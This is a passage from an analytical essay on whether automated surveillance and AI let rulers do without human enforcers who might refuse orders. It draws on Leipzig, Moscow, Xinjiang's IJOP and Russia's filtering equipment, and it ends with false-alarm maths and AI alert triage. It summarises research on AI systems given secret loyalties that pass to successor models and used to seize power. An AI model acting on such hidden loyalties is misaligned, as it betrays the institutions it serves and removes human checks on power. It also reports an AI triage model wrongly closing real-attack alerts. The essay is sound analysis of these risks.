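or nothing if that number is negative. Here α measures its competence and γ the share of its gains that it would lose if the regime fell. Even an agency that would lose everything keeps half the budget for itself. If B is 0.8, α is 1 and γ is 0.8, it spends only about a third of the money on security. The formula depends on simple assumptions, among them that the ruler can't see or punish the diversion. But it helps explain how the East German secret police, the Stasi, could be the world's largest relative to population and still fail in 1989.

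### Leipzig and Moscow

On the evening of 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched along the ring road around the centre of Leipzig to demand reform. Police had violently broken up protests in several East German cities over the previous days, and the country's leaders had publicly endorsed China's massacre of protesters that June. Some 8,000 police, soldiers and militia members stood ready in the city. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary.

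That afternoon three local party secretaries joined a theologian, a cabaret performer and the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which was broadcast over loudspeakers in the streets. As the marchers neared the main railway station, the acting party chief of the district, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, who oversaw security in the national leadership, said he would call back. When no call came, Hackenberg and the district police chief told their forces to hold back and act only in self-defence. After the march had passed, Krenz called to approve the decision. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

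Historians have found no order to shoot that day, so we can't say that anyone in Leipzig disobeyed one. Local Stasi offices may have refused more plainly the day before, when, according to a history that Dragu and Gieczewski cite, they ignored their minister's order to begin mass arrests. Hackenberg used a more modest form of discretion when he asked a question, waited, and declined to start a massacre on his own responsibility. The marchers got through because the people in charge did nothing, which was enough only because the forces would not attack without an order.

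On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence and interior ministers, had President Mikhail Gorbachev confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning they announced a state of emergency and sent tanks and several thousand soldiers into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denounced the takeover from on top of a tank outside the Russian parliament. A tank unit switched to the parliament's side, while some senior generals stalled or kept in touch with both camps. On the night of 20 August, the plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where thousands of civilians had gathered. Alpha's officers refused because they thought an assault would probably cause bloodshed. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, the defence minister ordered the troops out the next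 morning, and the coup collapsed.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, explains why a few refusals could have such a large effect. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers, so each does what they expect the others to do. Plotters succeed by making victory look certain, so they often seize the broadcasting station. The Moscow plotters formally controlled the army, the police and the KGB, but they failed to arrest Yeltsin, and state television showed him on the tank. Once officers had reason to doubt the coup would succeed, each refusal made it safer for others to refuse.

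Both cases are famous because the enforcers held back, which makes them a poor guide to how often that happens. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in under other officers. In Syria in 2011, much of the army stayed with the regime. Svolik suggests that Alawite officers expected to fall with Bashar, Asad's son and successor, and Bou Nassif, in *Endgames*, connects what officers did that year to earlier coup-proofing. Discretion also doesn't always serve democracy, since the Soviet ministers who launched the coup were using theirs.

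### The argument that AI ends the dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would let a ruler do without all these people. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three risk factors.

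- Singular loyalty. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.

- Secret loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most probably an executive of the company that built it. If such a system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army.

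- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan political strategy or hack the machines that a military already relies on.

According to the paper, the leaders of a successful coup could then replace even their closest allies. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

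The April 2025 report stressed that all three factors depended on far more capable AI than existed then. The gap has narrowed most visibly in hacking. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations, including Apple and Google, early access so they could repair their systems. A developer therefore decided who could use a dangerous capability first. But sharing it with a group of large companies is very different from one person monopolising it, and no government has replaced its army with machines that obey one person.

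Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anybody plots. They argue that a government's security apparatus connects it to the population in two ways. If the government badly harms the people it recruits soldiers and police from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Organisations and individuals within the apparatus can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both connections, and states have ordinary reasons to automate, such as competing with rivals, cutting costs and replacing officials who might take bribes or build up their own power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

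There is good historical evidence that rulers depended on enforcers and sometimes fell when enforcers held back. The claim that machines will do all of the enforcers' work rests on argument alone. Automated containment requires machines to do much less. It can't hold a street or storm a parliament, but it can freeze an account or cut off a telephone, and the question is how much those powers help an operator stay in control.

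In Svolik's account, a dictator needs soldiers when a crowd grows too large for the police. If an automated containment system kept crowds below that size, its operator would not need the army, which would then have no chance to refuse or to demand something in return. The 1989 Leipzig protests suggest a limit. The marchers gathered after regular Monday prayers and had no central leadership whose telephones the state could have cut off, so an automated system would have had to act against tens of thousands of people at once. Whether digital surveillance has prevented protests on that scale is an empirical question.

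Automation might also remove the trade-off that Greitens describes. Rulers split their secret police because the chief of a single, well-informed agency could turn on them. A shared database with no powerful chief, to which only the ruler had full access, would offer good intelligence without that danger. But the ruler would still depend on the people who build and maintain the access controls.

### Does the dependence move to the engineers?

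A ruler who uses an automated containment system still depends on people who could refuse to cooperate, including programmers, administrators, data-centre technicians, and the companies that supply chips and software. How much protection this offers depends on how many of them the ruler needs, how easily the ruler can replace them, and whether they can see what their work is used for.

Quinlivan's arithmetic illustrates how few enforcers a ruling family can supply from its own ranks. The Saudi royal family makes up about 0.2% of the population, and 14.4% of Saudis are men aged 20 to 39. If the family has the same age structure, it can supply about 0.29 such men per 1,000 inhabitants, or roughly 5,800 in a country of 20 million. That is a seventh of an ordinary police force and about a seventieth of what a country in serious conflict might need. The family could never police such a country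 with its own men, but it might be able to fill every sensitive post in an automated system. Automation therefore relaxes the limit that forced Saddam Hussein to recruit guards he also had to protect himself from, although the family would have to train enough relatives as engineers, and somebody would still have to police the streets.

A smaller staff also keeps secrets better, as Grimes's estimates for programmes of different sizes suggested. But each remaining person may matter more. A soldier who refuses orders removes only one rifle, while an administrator with release authority might free everybody the system has contained. The guardianship dilemma therefore remains on a smaller scale, and a ruler could respond in the traditional way, by having two teams watch each other or requiring two people to approve any change. Either measure adds people, which makes it more likely that somebody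 will object.

Engineers with rare skills are harder to replace than conscripts, but their refusal often doesn't stop the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. The officials in Forethought's own example of resistance, the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, could also be replaced. The US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him. Nixon was hurt instead by the outcry from the public, whom he could not replace.

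Suppliers, particularly foreign ones, may have more leverage. A company with customers in many countries loses little if one ruler falls. In Dragu and Gieczewski's terms, its γ is low, and an agent with a low γ puts less effort into keeping the regime in power. A ruler who can choose among several suppliers depends less on any one of them, and a ruler with a copy of the software and enough spare machines may manage without them for a while.

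Engineers also see less of their work's effects than soldiers do. The soldiers in Leipzig could see whom they might have to shoot. An engineer who adjusts a rule against bulk copying, like the one in the clerk's firm, may not know that the next person it catches will be copying evidence of bribery, and a data-centre technician sees only racks of servers. Sometimes, though, technical staff see far more than a soldier could. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the PRISM programme, had access to documents about many operations through his work as a systems administrator. An operator who learned from that case would divide the work so that nobody could understand the whole.

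Forethought's analysis implies that this check will weaken. Giving a prominent AI system a secret loyalty currently takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI takes over AI development, an executive could have the work done with few or no human colleagues around. The engineers' leverage would then decline, as the soldiers' did, because machines could do their work.

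A ruler who replaces human enforcers with machines also loses a source of warning. According to *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), officials who deal with protesters often know better than their superiors which protests they cannot control, and this knowledge gives them room to defy orders. A ruler can learn from their reluctance that a policy is about to fail. Software that contains people whenever a score passes 80 gives no such warning, so its operator might learn that the threshold was wrong only when an uprising begins.

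The largest change may be that hesitation no longer stops repression. Repression by human enforcers needs their cooperation each time, which is why Hackenberg could stop it by waiting for a telephone call. A preauthorised action needs consent only once, perhaps years in advance, from people who were thinking about thieves or terrorists. If the engineers later go on strike, the system keeps running until something breaks or its rules go out of date. To stop it immediately, an engineer would have to log in and switch it off, and the log would record who did it.

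## Does automated surveillance and enforcement keep governments in power?

Surveillance has helped some governments reduce protest, but no study has shown that an automated containment system kept a government in office. The two closest cases are in Xinjiang, in north-western China, and in Russia. In Xinjiang, software picks out suspects, but people do nearly all the detaining. In Russia, filtering equipment blocks internet connections automatically but can't make arrests.

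### Xinjiang's lists of suspects

Since late 2016, the Chinese authorities have detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central system that gathers data on residents and flags some of them as suspicious. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app that officials use to exchange information with the platform. The researchers couldn't log in to the central system, and how it works remains largely unknown, but the app's code shows what officials had to ask, record and do.

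Data collection is partly automatic. Cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and sensors that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones supply data. Since 2014 the government has also sent 200,000 officials on home visits to record information that sensors can't collect, such as blood type and political affiliation.

Software does a crude first round of classification, much of which seems to rely on simple conditional rules. If the person driving a car isn't its registered owner, for instance, the system prompts an officer to investigate. Other rules flag people who use an unusual amount of electricity, stay abroad "too long" or have a relative with a new phone number. *From Democracies to Autocracies* likewise concludes that the logic behind the detentions is unsophisticated, even though the cameras are advanced.

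A flag starts an "investigative mission" rather than an automatic detention. An officer questions the person or their family, fills in a form and states whether the case needs more work. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that administrators then calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. Many used a 100-point scale and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur.

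Secret police bulletins obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as temporarily out of reach. Officials therefore sent to camps or arrested 89% of the 18,485 people whose cases they settled that week. The Chinese government calls the documents fabrications, but experts who examined them consider them authentic.

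Other evidence strongly suggests that the detention rate was high because officers approved whatever the software produced, not because the software was accurate. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture and found that the vast majority of those flagged had probably been detained for everyday, lawful behaviour. An engineer who had worked for the regional government said officers heard that "computers cannot lie". Former officials told Kang that their superiors set arrest quotas, which would have given officers little reason to question the software's lists.

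The platform comes nearest to automated containment at checkpoints. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had been out of detention and moving around freely for a week when an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers told him the list changed every day and he should stay away from public places. Nobody had notified him, and he had no way to appeal. People still carried out the stop, but the app's code includes a field for what officers should do with a person the system recognises: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest at once. These actions are preauthorised, so the officer has little to decide.

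Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers while building its surveillance network, so the platform didn't replace human enforcers. The app also monitored them, recording officers' locations when they submitted reports and scoring officials on how well they completed their tasks. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, told Kang that in 2018 he was too frightened to object when colleagues took away a young police officer who had himself forced many people into the camps. In East Germany, Hackenberg could hold back in Leipzig partly because nobody in Berlin was tracking him minute by minute. An operator who can track enforcers that closely may not need robots to prevent them from hesitating.

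It is harder to say whose position the platform secured. Xinjiang has less than 2% of China's population, and its Uyghurs could never have removed the Communist Party from power. Chen Quanguo, the regional party secretary and the official most closely associated with the crackdown, had enormous power over residents, but that did not stop Beijing from replacing him in December 2021.

Kang also describes a land dispute in the eastern province of Jiangsu that looks more like entrenchment, though on a small scale. In 2009 local officials ordered the Yang family and more than 300 others off their land. The Yangs sued, and in June 2015 a judge ruled the seizure illegal. Weeks later, police across China rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers, identified with the help of a national police data system called the Golden Shield, and the Yangs learned that their judgment would be overturned. They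 have since tried about 20 times to take their complaint to Beijing. The authorities receive their train and hotel bookings, and masked men often seize them before they leave. Software provides only the warning and people do everything else, but together they make local officials harder to correct, because the complaint rarely reaches anyone above them.

### Russia's filters

Until 2019, internet censorship in Russia depended on private companies. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a register of banned sites, and thousands of internet providers had to block them using whatever method they chose, with uneven results. In May 2019 President Putin signed the "Sovereign RuNet" law, which requires providers to install filtering equipment that the state supplies free of charge. Although the providers own the networks, Roskomnadzor controls this equipment, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, centrally.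 A provider's staff can therefore no longer weaken a blocking order by carrying it out badly.

Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, tested the equipment by sending traffic from three home connections in Russia and probing Russian networks from abroad. The devices sit directly in the path of the traffic and inspect it. Three things trigger them: a banned destination address, the fingerprint of a newer connection method called QUIC, and the name of the requested site, which browsers usually send unencrypted even when they encrypt the rest of the exchange. Once triggered, a device interferes with the connection in one of six ways. The team found more than a million internet addresses behind such devices, across 650 networks. In 70% of cases, the device was no more than two network steps from the end user.

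This system collects and classifies data and acts on it automatically, while officials write the rules and can withdraw them. The law lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, act against sites that aren't on the public register. When it slowed Twitter across Russia in March 2021, Twitter's addresses weren't on the register. A company that wants access restored may therefore have no formal listing to contest.

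In 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to stop the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of Amazon and Google addresses, but Telegram kept working, and the regulator gave up in 2020. The new equipment let Russia try again, and according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026), it has made a ban much harder to evade.

The second attempt came in stages. In August 2025 the authorities announced that they were blocking calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, saying this would prevent fraud and stop people recruiting Russians for sabotage (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In November the regulator, Roskomnadzor, said a gradual approach gave users time to switch, and recommended "national services" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). WhatsApp then had around 97 million users in Russia. On 10 February 2026 Roskomnadzor confirmed new restrictions on Telegram. A Moscow court also fined the company 10.8 million roubles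 for failing to remove banned content, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026). Two days after Roskomnadzor's confirmation, the government announced that it had blocked WhatsApp, according to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026).

When Russia moved to block WhatsApp, the company said the aim was to push people towards a state-backed rival, Max (Sobhan, 2026, *Russia moves to block WhatsApp, pushes state-backed rival*). Max lacks the end-to-end encryption that would prevent its operator from reading messages. Blocking alone can deprive a government of information. In *Repression Technology* (2020), a study of the Syrian civil war, Anita Gohdes found that government killings were more targeted where people had internet access and more indiscriminate where they didn't. A government that moves conversations onto an app it can read avoids that loss.

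Moscow also uses automated detection against individuals. Its metro has a face recognition system called Sfera, which the city introduced as a way for passengers to pay. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites reports that by 2022 the police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many residents with a history of protesting said officers had arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. In the earlier detection model, a system like this raises p, the daily chance that the authorities catch a given member, mostly for people they already know.

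### Evasion and backlash

The blocks at first drove many users away. *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reports that by June 2026, WhatsApp's Russian audience had shrunk by 43% and Telegram's by 49%. Some of this fall may be due to restrictions on mobile internet, which had also led Russians to spend less time online generally. *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (Ynetnews, 2026) describes how people kept using blocked services through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the destination of their traffic, and carried a separate phone for state apps.

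Use of the blocked apps then began to recover, apparently because people needed time to learn how to get round the blocks. Antipov's *Заблокированные, но живее всех живых* (2026) reported that in July, Instagram and Discord, which Russia had blocked years earlier, were gaining users faster than the recently restricted messengers. In October, CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reported the first growth in WhatsApp's Android audience since the blocks began.

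Censors also adapt, and the Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, has found that they usually target a method of evasion once it becomes uniform, visible and popular. By late November 2026, the proxy servers that people use to reach Telegram lasted only minutes, according to Antipov (2026), in *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок*. By then the equipment could pick out single connections, so the regulator no longer had to block whole ranges of addresses and break unrelated services, as it had in 2018.

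A censorship filter that people can bypass may still serve a government well if those who bypass it don't use that access for politics. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship. Free access alone had little effect on what students read or believed. Only those whom the researchers also encouraged to read foreign news began to seek it out, and they kept doing so afterwards.

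Suddenly blocking a popular site can increase access to censored information. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, millions of users in China got VPNs to regain access. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), found that many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked long before. Russia's staged approach may have avoided some of this because it never gave everyone the same reason to look for a VPN on the same day.

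In September 2025 Nepal's government ordered providers to block 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with it. Four days later, young people who were already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 of them. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Nepal is a democracy with a weaker security apparatus than Russia's, and the killings probably did more than the block to bring the government down. But the case shows that cutting off everybody at once can give scattered, discontented people a shared grievance.

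### Does surveillance reduce protest?

The most careful quantitative study is *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The four economists combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more face recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

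It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. Places with more cameras might therefore have more protests even if every camera helped to prevent them. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest and which local governments can't control. They compared how much good weather for protesting raised unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology and in places that had not. Unrest rose less where the government had bought more.

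This is good evidence that face recognition, or something that came with it, dampened protest. The weather is random, but cities choose when to buy cameras, and one that buys them after a riot may also hire more police, pay off the protesters' leaders or pressure local journalists. Any of these could weaken the effect of a sunny day. The study also takes its count of unrest from the news, so a city that got better at keeping protests out of the press would look calmer in the data. Most local unrest in China concerns matters such as wages or land, so fewer incidents don't necessarily mean that the national leadership is safer.

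The study also found that the technology improved as governments bought it. Firms that won government contracts produced about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers. If the purchases also reduce unrest, governments and firms strengthen each other, because governments get better tools and firms get money and data to develop the next ones.

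*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) examines how governments use the information they get from surveillance. In its theory, a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population reasonably content with schools, clinics and other public goods to prevent an uprising. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content, so the ruler spends less on public goods. People who never oppose the government therefore lose out too.

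To test this, Xu compared how Chinese counties changed after receiving the Golden Shield, which reached them at different times, with how other counties changed over the same period. Spending on public security and arrests of political activists rose, while the provision of public goods fell. The comparison is valid only if the counties would otherwise have developed in parallel. Part of the extra security spending might also have been the cost of running the new system, but that wouldn't explain the additional arrests. The overall pattern matches what Kulveit and colleagues fear on a larger scale, that states will do less for their people as they come to need them less.

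New technology helps opponents as well, since they can use it to find one another. Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu formally model both effects in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021). They find that technological progress leads to more abuses aimed at preventing opposition and makes the government more likely to succeed. This result depends on the government gaining more from prevention when opponents try harder to organise, while opponents gain less from organising when the government tries harder to stop them.

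A simpler model gives a less one-sided answer, which shows how much depends on assumptions. In a standard economic contest, both sides choose how much effort to spend. Let a and b measure how effective technology makes the government's and the opposition's effort, and V and W how much each side values winning. In equilibrium, the government wins with probability

aV/(aV + bW).

If technology doubles both a and b, nothing changes. If both sides value winning equally and start out equally effective, and technology then quadruples a but only doubles b, the government's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. So in this model, better surveillance helps the government only if it improves faster than the tools for escaping it. The Russian messaging figures show that which of the two is improving faster can change within months.

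None of these studies measures how long governments last, but *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, does. It examined 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 of which collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and found that those that survived had used significantly more digital repression on average. Digital repression may have helped them survive, but one would expect a difference even if it had no effect. Governments such as China's that can afford advanced surveillance and have officials competent enough to run it tend to be richer and better organised than others, and would probably last longer anyway. A government about to fall may also have no time to build such systems.

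Coups are a more common threat to dictators than protests are, and even reliable evidence that surveillance stops protest would be little evidence that it prevents coups. The same tools might help a ruler watch generals and ministers, but none of the studies of protest tests that.

### The information problem of autocrats

In late November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese people believed that the country's strict Covid restrictions had kept the victims from escaping. Crowds protested first in Urumqi and then in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. As in Leipzig, the protests had no central organisation for the authorities to shut down.

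Surveillance didn't prevent China's largest wave of political protest in decades, even in the region with the heaviest surveillance, although the crowds in Urumqi seem to have been mostly Han Chinese and not Uyghur. It was more useful afterwards, when police used phone location data to trace people who had been near the protests. The demonstrations didn't resume, but the government also abandoned its Covid policy within weeks. The protesters won that concession without coming close to bringing down the government.

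The Chinese leadership had apparently misjudged how angry people were. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will make such mistakes more likely. Autocrats have always struggled to learn what their subjects think, because people are afraid to tell them. Machine learning can draw conclusions from what people do instead, but frightened people also change what they do, so a system trained on their behaviour learns from actions that hide their views. Its predictions then influence whom officials punish, and the punishments become part of the data for its next predictions.

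The platform in Xinjiang could easily produce such a loop. One of its warning signs is avoiding the front door of one's home. If officers detain people for that, the records will show that many detainees avoided their front doors, and the rule will look like a success even if officers never found a terrorist.

Some experimental evidence supports the argument. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, Eddie Yang trained AI models to detect politically sensitive posts using data from Chinese social media. The more repression had shaped the data, the less accurate the models were, because people had censored themselves. More data of the same kind did little to help. Data from outside China, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy, so an autocrat may partly escape the problem by training models on data from other countries.

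This only seems to contradict Xu's argument that surveillance solves the information problem, because the two concern different things a ruler might want to know. Cameras and phone records can show who met whom, which is enough to find an organiser. They reveal much less about how many people would join a crowd if one formed. A government could therefore become very good at arresting activists and still fail to see an uprising coming.

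Suppressing all protest may be unwise, partly because protest gives a government information. Peter Lorentzen argued in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) that China's leaders had reason to tolerate small, local protests because these revealed where officials were corrupt or people were desperate. In the Jiangsu case, the family's trips to Beijing could have informed leaders in the same way, but local police spent about $37,000 to prevent that. Local officials who run a surveillance system may use it to keep information from their superiors.

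### Autonomous AI and central databases

Handing more decisions to AI might make the problem worse. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI systems which learn and act autonomously will escape the control of authoritarian states as well as democratic ones. His central claim is that such systems have no legal personality and don't respond to sanctions, so the law can neither permit nor punish what they do. States adopt them for efficiency, come to rely on them, and gradually lose control of their own basic functions. Veitch compares this to a market crash or air pollution, which no autocrat can stop at the border.

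The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI might only have to manipulate one suspicious person at the top of a dictatorship, whereas it would have to win over many separate institutions in a democracy.

Both arguments concern systems that no government is known to have put in charge of repression. The rules in Xinjiang were simple enough for officials to write and change by hand, and Roskomnadzor evidently keeps firm control of its filters. Veitch also moves rather quickly from the claim that the law can't punish an AI to the claim that the state can't control it. A government can switch off a program without deciding whether it has legal personality. The argument is stronger if officials depend on the system so heavily that switching it off would leave them without the information they need, but someone would have to show that dependence in a particular case.

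The danger from human intruders is better documented. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a group of activist hackers, formed after President Alexander Lukashenko crushed mass protests over the disputed election of August 2020. In 2021 they broke into the interior ministry's systems and copied the national passport database, recordings of tapped phone calls and details of police informers. In January 2022 they encrypted servers of the state railway to slow Russian troops moving into Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, and demanded the release of 50 political prisoners who needed medical care.

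The records stolen in these break-ins exposed the government's own staff. A police officer who had beaten protesters while wearing a mask could expect neighbours to learn about it, which makes repression riskier for the people who carry it out. Paper files in hundreds of local offices would have been much harder to steal all at once. China has had similar leaks. In 2019 a security researcher found that SenseNets, a face recognition company, had left a database open on the internet that tracked the movements of more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang. In 2022 journalists published photographs of thousands of detainees that a hacker had taken from police computers in Xinjiang.

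The damage to the rulers has so far been bearable. The Chinese leadership faced sanctions and bad publicity over Xinjiang but no serious threat to its position. Lukashenko didn't release the 50 prisoners in response to the railway attack, the trains soon ran again, and in January 2025 he claimed a seventh term with 87% of the vote.

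## How often do these systems hit the wrong target, and who gets errors corrected?

Most people detained in Xinjiang after a computer flagged them had probably broken no law. Crude rules partly explain this, but even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when the threat is rare enough.

### Why most alarms are false

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real threats. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied this to computer security. He found that, under reasonable assumptions, the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its rate of false alarms.

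Suppose a company's computers log a million events a day, 20 of which are real attacks. The detector flags 99% of attacks and only 0.1% of harmless events. On an average day, it flags about 20 events correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If every flag triggers containment, about 98% of containment actions target someone innocent.

In general, if π is the base rate, d the share of attacks detected and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct actions is

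πd/(πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising the detection rate, d, from 99% to 100% would lift the share of correct actions only from 1.94% to 1.96%. For half of the actions to be correct, the false-positive rate, f, would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.002%, or one mistake in 50,000 harmless events.

If the million events come from 10,000 employees with 100 events each, about 950 employees would wrongly lose access on an average day. No company could work like that, so its administrators would raise the alarm threshold and accept missing more attacks. An operator who loses nothing when innocent people lose access has less reason to raise the threshold.

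Further evidence can improve the odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given event is an attack are about 1 to 50,000. The alarm multiplies them by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%), to about 1 to 50. A second check that recognises 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms multiplies the odds by another 95, to nearly 2 to 1. With both checks, the company acts wrongly about 10 times a day instead of 1,000, but misses about one more attack a day.

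This works only if the second check brings new information. When the clerk signs in from a foreign hotel, the country, the hour and the network are all unusual, but one business trip explains all three. The records may also be poor. Antipov points out that server clocks often disagree, and that administrators install programs without telling the security team, which leaves the software with no record to compare a suspicious change with.

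Operators can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. After the first alarm, the software might ask the employee to confirm the sign-in on a phone, and disable the account only if that check also points to an attack. A thousand people would then spend a few seconds confirming a sign-in, but only ten would lose a morning's work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is risky, though, if intruders start moving to other machines after 18 minutes.

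### Asking an AI, or a person, to check

Companies often have too few people for a second check. Antipov cites a survey of 1,450 security specialists by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. In the survey, organisations received an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and never dealt with 63% of them. Many firms now want AI to investigate alerts instead.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Human analysts working under time pressure typically manage 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively. Even at the AI's rates, the system in the example above would act on about 266 false alarms and 19 real attacks a day, so 93% of its actions would be mistakes.

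An AI that rejects more false alarms may also reject more real attacks. In a November 2026 experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms but also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. Better procedures seem to reduce such errors. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a second AI independently judged the first one's conclusion and required stronger evidence before closing an alert, and the share of missed attacks fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The paper still recommends human review for decisions with serious consequences.

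Human review can also cause attacks to be missed. In a model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), false alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6% to 0.7% when analysts check all alerts instead of 12% of them. Detection also falls, from 97% to 89%, because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of the attacks they look at. At the base rate in the example, 0.7% would still mean about 7,000 mistaken actions a day.

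Human review adds less protection when the reviewer defers to the software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) asked 167 professional analysts to sort 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI, while another saw the verdict and reasoning of a Microsoft AI agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working alone. The analysts knew that about one in twenty of the agent's "harmless" verdicts was wrong.

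The analysts did not defer in the same way when the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious. 54% of them got it wrong, compared with 48% of analysts without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent correctly called an email harmless, analysts' accuracy rose from 65% to 86%. So over-reliance in this trial made analysts less likely to catch malicious emails that the AI had cleared. If the same happens when the software judges people, an operator who gets an ally's activity marked as harmless also makes human reviewers less likely to question it.

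Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. That agreement could equally be a reason for analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the agent's.

Evidence from live work also suggests that analysts question an AI's accusations. In the deployment described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts and an AI assistant disagreed outright about seven tickets. In all seven, the AI flagged the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the case as harmless, although the AI was clearly wrong in only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how much people over-rely on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

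Security staff worry more about missed attacks than false alarms. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance above the risk that an AI invents facts. One wanted models tuned towards false positives, because an analyst can check and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack may be very expensive. That makes sense when an alarm only puts a ticket in a queue, but if the alarm triggers containment, somebody loses access before the analyst looks.

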